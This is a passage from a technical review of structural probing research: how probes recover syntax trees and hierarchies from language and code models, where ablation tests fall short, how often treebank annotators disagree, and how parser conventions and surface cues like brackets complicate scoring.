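The best layers were in the middle and later parts of the networks, at about layers 25 to 35 in the larger models. The probes also fitted better on examples that the model had solved correctly. That is what one would expect if the model uses its map of the tree to find the path, but there is a simpler explanation. A correct answer is a shortest path, so the number of steps between two nodes in the answer is also their distance in the tree:

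```
task                 answer       edges from 6
6 to 4               6 0 5 3 4    0 1 2 3 4
6 to 2, then to 5    6 0 2 0 5    0 1 2 1 2
```

A probe that reads only each token's position in the line would get every distance in the first answer right, because the positions form a straight line, which ordinary Euclidean distance fits exactly. This probe would also do worse on wrong answers, where the steps and the distances no longer match. Shuffling the labels does not expose the shortcut, since it destroys their link with position as well as their link with the tree. Answers that double back can test for it, like the second one, where the two mentions of 0 are two steps apart but should have a distance of 0. The researchers show plots of answers like this in which the projected points follow the tree, but they chose the examples for their quality.

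The shortcut could also explain part of the transfer result. The researchers applied probes fitted on trees of depth 1 and 2 to trees of depth 3 and 4, some with up to half their nodes missing. The distance probe transferred, but the depth probe transferred only weakly. A step along an answer means the same in a larger tree, whereas the depth probe has to extrapolate to depths absent from its training data.

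The method also gave weaker results on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. These problems don't come with a tree, so a language model judged which earlier steps each step of a solution depends on. The dependencies form a graph rather than a tree, because a step can depend on several others. On 400 solutions by the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth, compared with 0.26 and 0.52 for the chat model of the same size. Position probably contributes to the depth score here too, since later steps tend to be deeper. The researchers attribute the chat model's slightly better depth score to its shorter solutions, in which depth rises more steadily.

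Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *LLMs Think with DAGs*. They probed Qwen3 models on logic puzzles, where the nodes of the graph are premises and conclusions. To obtain a node's hidden state, they gave the model the puzzle followed by that one statement, without a solution, so the order of the steps could not leak into it. The probes recovered depth, distance and direct links best around layer 25 of the 14-billion-parameter model, and scored far higher than a probe that received the statement without the puzzle.

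### Removing the subspace

Ablation tests whether a model depends on a subspace by deleting that part of its hidden states as it runs. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. The ablated hidden state is

$$h' = h - UU^{T}h$$

Here $U$ has six columns, five from the distance probe and one from the depth probe. The researchers applied this ablation at one layer, had the models answer again, and looked only at the examples the models had originally solved. For comparison, they removed random subspaces of the same dimension, or principal components.

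On the tree task, removing the probed subspace did more damage than removing a random one, but not more than removing the principal components of the tree tokens. Those components can be computed without knowing the tree, so the result does not show that the tree directions are special. The random subspace is also a weak control because it contains much less of the variance. The hidden states have more than a thousand dimensions, so six random directions carry well under 1 per cent of the variance on average, while the probe's directions come from the ten that carry about 90 per cent. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from removing more variance, whatever it encodes.

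These are the losses on the word problems, as a percentage of the problems that each 14-billion model had originally solved:

| Removed | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth direction | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance subspace | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Both | 4.40 | 39.02 |

The reasoning model had solved 364 problems, so its losses are 10, 11, 20 and 16 problems. Removing both parts did less damage than removing the distance subspace alone, which suggests that differences of a few problems are noise. The chat model's losses are far too large to be noise. The researchers think they occur because the chat model's computation is more fragile and more concentrated in one place, not because it represents the hierarchy better.

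Counting only originally solved problems can also mislead, as the results on HiBench show. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiBench*, collected 30 tasks on hierarchical structures, and the H-probes study used two of them with the 14-billion reasoning model. In one, the model has to name the nearest common ancestor of two nodes. The depth probe did very well on the two tasks (a correlation of 0.91) and the distance probe less so (0.37). Of 82 held-out questions about ancestors, the model had answered 33 correctly:

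| | Kept, of 33 right answers | Corrected, of 49 wrong answers | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probed subspace removed | 17 | 16 | 33 |
| Random subspace removed | 24 | 11 | 35 |

Removing the probed subspace made almost half of the right answers wrong, but it also corrected just as many wrong ones, so the total stayed the same. If the model needed these directions to find ancestors, removing them should not have corrected so many answers. It is unclear whether the same happened on the word problems, because those figures count only the right answers that became wrong.

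The other task asks whether a given node is a leaf. The model got 2 of the 83 yes-or-no questions right, far fewer than it would by guessing, so it probably answered in the wrong format. The researchers draw no causal conclusion from this task.

### What a loss of accuracy can show

Even a large, specific drop in accuracy after ablation does not show whether the model needs the tree. Yuhang Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that removing a probe's directions usually does not remove the information. Suppose a network stores a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Ablation leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new one fitted to the ablated states reads $y$ from the second coordinate. If the rest of the network uses the first coordinate, accuracy collapses although $y$ is still there. If it uses the second, accuracy does not change,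 although the network may need $y$.

Jiang found this in small networks trained to output the nesting depth of bracket strings. Deleting one direction reduced their accuracy by up to about a third, yet a refitted probe still recovered the depth perfectly. He then repeatedly fitted a probe and deleted its direction. In a transformer with 128-dimensional hidden states, deleting 32 directions this way eliminated 83 per cent of the accuracy above chance, compared with 4 per cent for 32 random directions. Even after 100 deletions, a new probe was right 31 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for guessing.

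The H-probes results probably have the same weakness. The probes improved substantially when the researchers kept 50 principal components instead of 10, which means that much of the tree information lies outside the six directions they removed. Refitting the probes to the ablated hidden states would show how much was left. Jiang also removed random directions that carry about the same variance as each probe direction. This did almost no damage in his networks, so the loss came from removing the particular probe directions. The same control would help separate the two explanations for H-probes.

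Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), who also worked on H-probes, got nearly the opposite result in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on bracket strings with 20 or more bracket types and fitted probes for depth and distance. Removing the eight most important directions of the distance probe lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. In the harder versions of the task, blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 points. They conclude that the networks encode depth and distance but depend on this one attention link.

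The evidence for the link is strong, but the evidence that depth and distance play no part is weaker. The distance probe reached a correlation of only 0.35, and removing a subspace that barely encodes distance is a poor test of whether the network uses distance. The probes also read the output of the last layer, after attention has found the matching bracket. When Sharma and colleagues removed the same directions from the vectors that the second layer uses to compute its attention weights, the weight on the matching bracket fell by at least 0.78. The directions thus seem to help the network find the bracket, after which it no longer needs them.

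Researchers can also change a representation instead of deleting it. Earlier researchers had adjusted BERT's hidden states until a structural probe decoded a different parse of the sentence. This changed BERT's predictions, but not those of a version trained to answer questions. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) reports several cases in which a new kind of probe revealed an effect that this method had missed, so the choice of probe may also explain a null result.

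Zhong and colleagues moved the hidden states of Qwen3-4B towards the true graph while the model was solving puzzles, and some wrong answers became right. This is evidence that the probed directions can influence the answer. However, the true graph shows which statements lead to the conclusion, so the intervention may also have given the model information about the solution.

### A stated tree and a parsed one

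A model can write a path through a tree without representing the distances between nodes. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) describes a small transformer that finds paths in trees given as shuffled lists of edges, with 99.7 per cent accuracy on 15,000 new trees. It works backwards from the goal one edge at a time, which requires only each node's parent. In the tree above, it would start from 4, find its parent 3, and then find 5. Large language models may solve the task differently, but the distances that a probe recovers from a finished path could be a by-product of writing it.

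Parsing code is different because the network has to infer the tree from the tokens, and the inner nodes have no tokens of their own. In H-probes, every node of the tree has a number that the model writes out. A good score on these trees therefore shows that a model retains a tree it was given, while the syntactic subspace of CodeBERT is evidence about a tree the model had to infer. HiBench does not test whether a model can infer syntax trees, because its questions about code ask for running time and memory use. H-probes lists programming languages as a subject for future work.

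Models can use a structure better when the prompt states it than when the prompt only implies it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed four open-weight models a random walk across it. The distances between the words' hidden states came to match the grid. The models then had to infer a rule such as "two steps down" from examples and apply it to a new word, and on a four-by-four grid they were right only about 40 per cent of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75 per cent. Code is more like the walk, since its tokens imply a tree without stating it, although models have been trained on far more Python than random grids.

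## Exact grammars and annotated treebanks compared as tests of the probe

Researchers turned to code and artificial grammars partly because they expected exact trees to test the probe more cleanly than an annotated treebank would. The table compares the main experiments, starting with Hewitt and Manning's work on English. In a causal test, researchers change the hidden states and observe how the network's output changes.

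| Study | Source of the true tree | Trees per string | Model | Probe target | Baselines | Score | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Manning | Annotators | Sometimes several | BERT, ELMo (pre-trained) | Distance between words | Chain, embeddings, random recurrent layer | 82.5% of edges | No |
| Wan and colleagues | Parser | One | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT (pre-trained) | Distance between leaves | Input embeddings | Correlation 0.86 | No |
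| Hernández López and colleagues | Parser | One, if line breaks are kept | Five pre-trained models | Heights and labels | Input embeddings, random layers | F1 0.755 (Python) | No |
| Anand and colleagues | Parser | One | Pre-trained code models | Siblings, distances 2 to 6 | Guessing | 76% on distance (CodeBERT) | No |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Generating grammar | Nearly always one | GPT-2 variants from scratch | Ancestors of each token | Random network | 93–100% by level | No |
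| Zhao and colleagues | Generating grammar | Many | RoBERTa variants from scratch | Tree, span probabilities | Embeddings, random numbers | F1 73.7 (exact algorithm: 81.6) | No |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Generating grammar | One pairing of brackets | Small transformers from scratch | Nesting depth | Random depths, compiled network | Described as high | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Generating grammar | One pairing of brackets | Two-layer transformers from scratch | Depth, distance | Random directions | Correlation 0.35 (distance) | Yes |
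| Hupkes and colleagues | Generated expressions | One | Recurrent network from scratch | Intermediate results | Rival strategy | Correlation 0.95 | No |
| *H-Probes* (2026) | Stated in the prompt | One | Qwen models (pre-trained) | Distance, depth | Shuffled labels | Squared error 0.40 | Yes |

The scores measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the studies. The causal tests in the last column involve brackets or a tree given in the prompt, and none of these studies removed or edited the syntactic subspace of a pre-trained code model.

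### How often annotators disagree

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured how often annotators agreed on 300 sentences from the Penn Treebank. The annotators were five MIT linguistics students with months of practice. For each sentence, two of them drew a dependency tree from scratch, and two others each corrected one of the trees. The two trees had the same head for 93.07 per cent of words before correction and 94.17 per cent after. Both the head and the type of relation matched for 90.33 per cent of words after correction. About one word in 17 still had different heads in the two trees, which is more than one word in an average sentence.

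These figures give a rough ceiling for English. A probe that agreed perfectly with one annotator would score about 94 per cent against another. The probe on BERT-large found 82.5 per cent of the edges, so annotator disagreement could account for about a third of the edges it missed. The comparison is loose because Berzak and colleagues used a different dependency scheme and counted the direction of each edge. They also think that more training and better guidelines could raise agreement. Still, exact trees, which remove annotator disagreement, seem to remove only the smaller part of the English probe's error.

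Treebanks can also contain errors that don't show up as disagreement between annotators. To save time, treebank builders often have people correct trees drawn by an automatic parser. Berzak and colleagues tested this on 360 sentences by learners of English, using two parsers that were almost equally accurate on trees drawn by people (87.29 and 87.19 per cent of heads). When annotators corrected the first parser's trees, the first parser scored 91.86 per cent against the corrected trees and the second scored 89.16. When they corrected the second parser's trees, the second scored 91.22 and the first 88.65. The annotators had left some of the parser's mistakes uncorrected. Independent judges preferred the trees drawn by people in more than 60 per cent of the disagreements about heads.

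Other sentences have no single correct parse. *A framework for (under)specifying dependency syntax without overloading annotators* (2013) describes a notation that lets annotators leave an attachment open. By a lenient measure, its annotations were compatible with more than 90 per cent of the attachments in the English Web Treebank, but they also allowed many analyses that the treebank rules out. A probe scored against that treebank can lose points for a parse that careful annotators would accept.

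### Data, depth and length

*Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022) lists three advantages of text generated from a grammar. The true structure is known and unique, the task usually can't be solved without it, and researchers can generate as much text as they need. The structure is not unique in ambiguous grammars like those of Zhao and colleagues, though the exact algorithm still gives the best achievable score. For real code, it is doubtful that the task requires the structure, because a model can guess many masked tokens from their neighbours.

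The third advantage matters most for rare constructions. Vigneaux and colleagues studied how quickly accuracy falls with distance for 42 grammatical relations in English. They used only distances with at least five examples in the test set, and had to drop ten relations with fewer than three such distances. With a grammar, they could have generated thousands of examples at every distance.

Diego-Simón and colleagues brought some of this control to English. They trained probes on the English Web Treebank and found that accuracy fell with the distance between two words and with the depth of the link, while the predictability of the words hardly mattered. To separate distance from depth, they then generated 80,000 sentences from small grammars, with up to three levels of nesting. This is a sentence with nested relative clauses:

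```
The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves
```

The innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are adjacent however many clauses surround them. The probe still did worse on this pair as the nesting increased, so depth alone makes the task harder. Within one such sentence, though, the probe did better on the inner pairs than on outer ones such as "mouse" and "moves", which are nine words apart, so distance had a larger effect than depth.

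When even a single phrase separated the subject from its verb, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to attach the verb to both "mouse" and the nearby "cat", and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes. Most links in the treebank join adjacent words, so the probe may have learned a bias towards them. The models may also encode syntax in a form that a linear map distorts, or fail to encode some of it. These causes are hard to tell apart with a treebank, but with a grammar researchers can remove the first by training the probe on equal numbers of links at every distance. Diego-Simón and colleagues used the generated sentences only for testing, so unfamiliar text may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

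The studies of code made little use of the same opportunity. Anand and colleagues broke their scores down by tree distance and found that they fell steeply as distance grew, as in English. Wan and colleagues left snippets of more than 50 tokens out of their average, and Hernández López and colleagues gave no scores by length or depth. None of them tested pairs like `a + b * c` and `a * b + c`.

### Exact only relative to a parser

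A parser returns the same tree every time, but two parsers for one language can return different trees. Take this line of Python:

```
ok = a and b and c
```

Tree-sitter, which supplied the trees for the AST-Probe, and Python's own `ast` module parse it as follows:

```
tree-sitter                          Python's ast

expression_statement                 Assign
└── assignment                       ├── ok
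    ├── ok                           └── BoolOp (And)
    ├── =                                ├── a
    └── boolean_operator                 ├── b
        ├── boolean_operator             └── c
        │   ├── a
        │   ├── and
        │   └── b
        ├── and
        └── c
```

(The second drawing omits the marks that record whether a name is read or written.) The `ast` tree has no leaf for `=` or `and`, and it groups the names differently. Tree-sitter joins `a` and `b` first, so `a` is 2 edges from `b` and 3 from `c`. In the `ast` tree, each pair of names is 2 edges apart. Python evaluates the names from left to right and stops at the first false one. Both trees are consistent with this behaviour, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

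The conversion to a binary tree enlarges the difference. Suppose a researcher adds the two `and` tokens to the `ast` tree as children of the BoolOp. Under the AST-Probe's rules, the heights at the four gaps in `a and b and c` are then

```
tree-sitter:    2, 1, 3, 1
Python's ast:   4, 3, 2, 1
```

The probe has to learn that the widest gap is the third with tree-sitter's tree, but the first with the other parser's tree. Removing the ∅ nodes afterwards restores each parser's original tree, but the hidden states still have to fit one of the two orderings during training. None of the studies in the table fitted its probe to the trees of two parsers, which would show how much the score depends on the choice of parser.

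Treebanks depend on a convention too, and they also contain noise. *Evidence of Generative Syntax in LLMs* (Kennedy, 2025) applied a probe trained on dependency trees to constructions that have identical dependency trees but differ in generative syntax, a theory with deeper structures and silent elements. The predicted distances differed as the theory predicts. If differences in wording don't explain this, the models encode distinctions that the treebank's format can't express, and the usual score would count some of them as errors.

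A parser also cannot label every program, since, as Majdinasab and colleagues note, an AST exists only for syntactically correct code. Tree-sitter does return a tree for a broken program, with the faulty parts marked as errors, but how it recovers from an error is one more convention. Annotators can draw a tree for a learner's ungrammatical sentence because they can usually tell what the writer meant. The true tree is least certain for broken programs, the case where one would most like to compare a model's tree with its output.

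### Brackets, keywords and precedence

Programs mark much of their structure with visible tokens. In `f(g(x), y)`, counting the open brackets gives the nesting depth without any model:

| Token | `f` | `(` | `g` | `(` | `x` | `)` | `,` | `y` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets open after it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As in a Dyck language, the count also pairs the brackets, so `( x )` is one argument list and the outer brackets enclose the other. Joining each argument list to the name in front of it gives the calls `g(x)` and `f(g(x), y)`. The four inner nodes of Tree-sitter's tree for this expression are two calls and two argument lists. These two rules find all four with their labels, for a constituent F1 of 100 per cent.

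A probe that recovers this tree from CodeBERT therefore doesn't show that the network has learned more than counting. Keywords and indentation also make structure visible in the text, because `return` begins a return statement and an indented block ends where the indentation does.

No bracket marks operator precedence. In `a + b * c` the count is 0 at every token, and only knowledge of the two operators puts the product below the sum. Even so, some probes can get this right without a network. Give every gap beside a `+` a width of 4 and every gap beside a `*` a width of 2:

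```
a + b * c:   4, 4, 2, 2
a * b + c:   2, 2, 4, 4
```

Cutting at the widest gap each time, and at the first one in a tie, produces both trees correctly. The AST-Probe could learn these widths from input embeddings, since each gap beside an operator depends only on that operator and a name. With these widths, the rule fails on `a * (b + c)`, where the first cut must be beside the `*` although the gaps beside the `+` are wider. No fixed widths that treat all names alike give the correct tree for both this expression and `a * b + c`. Expressions that mix brackets with precedence are therefore a much better test of the AST-Probe than expressions with only one of these features.

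The simple pair is a harder test for the distance probe. The probe has to place `a` and `b` 3 edges apart in `a + b * c` and 2 apart in `a * b + c`, although their input embeddings are the same in both. To get the distances between names right in both expressions, it has to use context that the network has added.

English also has surface cues. Vigneaux and colleagues found that the probe recovers a relation better when its words are close together and its head words resemble one another. If their logarithms are natural, doubling all the distances in a relation lowers the predicted accuracy by about 17 points, and one extra bit of diversity among the heads lowers it by about 8. Distance, its spread and this diversity account for about 74 per cent of the variation in accuracy between relations. By analogy, constructs with a fixed keyword such as `while` should be easy for the probe to recover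 in code, and links between arbitrary names should be hard. That would fit the lower scores for identifiers that Anand and colleagues saw in some models.

Their study also includes a control that the code studies lack, a repeat of the analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with scrambled word order. None of their results carried over. Such a network has learned which words occur together but not how order expresses syntax, so it is a stricter baseline than random weights. Repeating this with a code model trained on shuffled tokens would test whether a probe can still recover the tree from brackets and keywords when their order meant nothing in training.

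Surface cues may also help explain why models trained only on English do so well on code. Karmakar and Robbes found that only CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT consistently beat BERT on tasks about code structure. They attributed this to the code models doing poorly, not to BERT doing well. Both their explanation and the one based on surface cues could hold if most of the score comes from cues that any model of text learns.

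Meaning is another cue. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) used Jabberwocky sentences, which keep English grammar but have invented words, to remove this cue. This control is easier to build for code, where one can replace every variable name in a function with a random string and use the parser to check that the tree hasn't changed.

### Reading the tree and using it

Exact grammars help mainly to test whether a probe recovers trees correctly, which is a separate question from whether the network uses them. Artificial grammars help most, because researchers can compute the true tree, the best achievable score and, with a compiled network, the quantities a probe should find. Real code also has a known true tree, but its surface cues make strong baselines essential. A treebank adds annotation noise, but it is the only one of the three that can show how well a probe works on English.

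Knowing the exact tree for an input does not show that a network uses that tree. Vigneaux and colleagues write that no one has yet proved that networks use the syntax that structural probes detect in English, and the same is true of the AST-Probe's subspace. Testing this requires intervening on the network and measuring an output that reveals the grouping. Bracket languages suit this test because the next closing bracket has only one correct type, and arithmetic suits it because the answer usually shows which operation came first.

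Ambiguity makes scoring harder, but it helps in testing whether a network uses the tree that a probe recovers. If a sentence has two legitimate readings, an experimenter can move the hidden states from one to the other and see whether the predictions change accordingly. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) made such edits in English models, using the depth probe, the distance probe, and versions of the distance probe with two and three layers, since a linear probe may miss the form of the tree that the network relies on. In Python, `a + b * c` has only one tree, so an edit towards the other produces hidden states that match no valid reading, and a change in the output could reflect damage. Ambiguous artificial grammars avoid this problem and also let an experimenter predict how large the change should be. Zhao and colleagues used such grammars but did not edit the hidden states.

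### From toy grammars to pre-trained models

Allen-Zhu and Li's networks had to track constituents to predict the next token well, because their grammars had three tokens and almost no local cues. CodeBERT could predict tokens well without doing so. A high score on an artificial grammar therefore shows that a transformer can learn to encode a hidden tree from strings alone, but it is weak evidence of how much of Python's tree a model trained on GitHub encodes.

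Mechanisms found in small networks may not carry over to larger ones either. In the two-layer networks of Sharma and colleagues, one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner passed most of the relevant information. A model with dozens of layers has many other ways to pass that information and may use several at once.

A method's failures on small networks carry over to larger ones better than its successes do. Wen and colleagues built networks that track brackets with uniform attention, so an attention map that looks nothing like a stack is weak evidence that a network of any size has not learned the nesting. After Jiang deleted the direction a probe used to read nesting depth, the small networks still contained the depth. Any ablation of a code model needs a check for such remaining information, because a larger network has more room for spare copies.

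The gap can also be narrowed by giving generated text to a pre-trained model. Diego-Simón and colleagues did this in English with Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and *H-Probes* did it with generated trees. For code, one could sample expressions from Python's grammar at fixed lengths and depths and feed them to a model trained on real programs. The parser would still supply the tree, and the depth would no longer depend on what programmers write. Deeply nested random expressions look little like real code, so a low score could mean only that the text is unlike the model's training data. Comparing it with the score on real functions of the same depth would help distinguish this from a failure to encode the tree.
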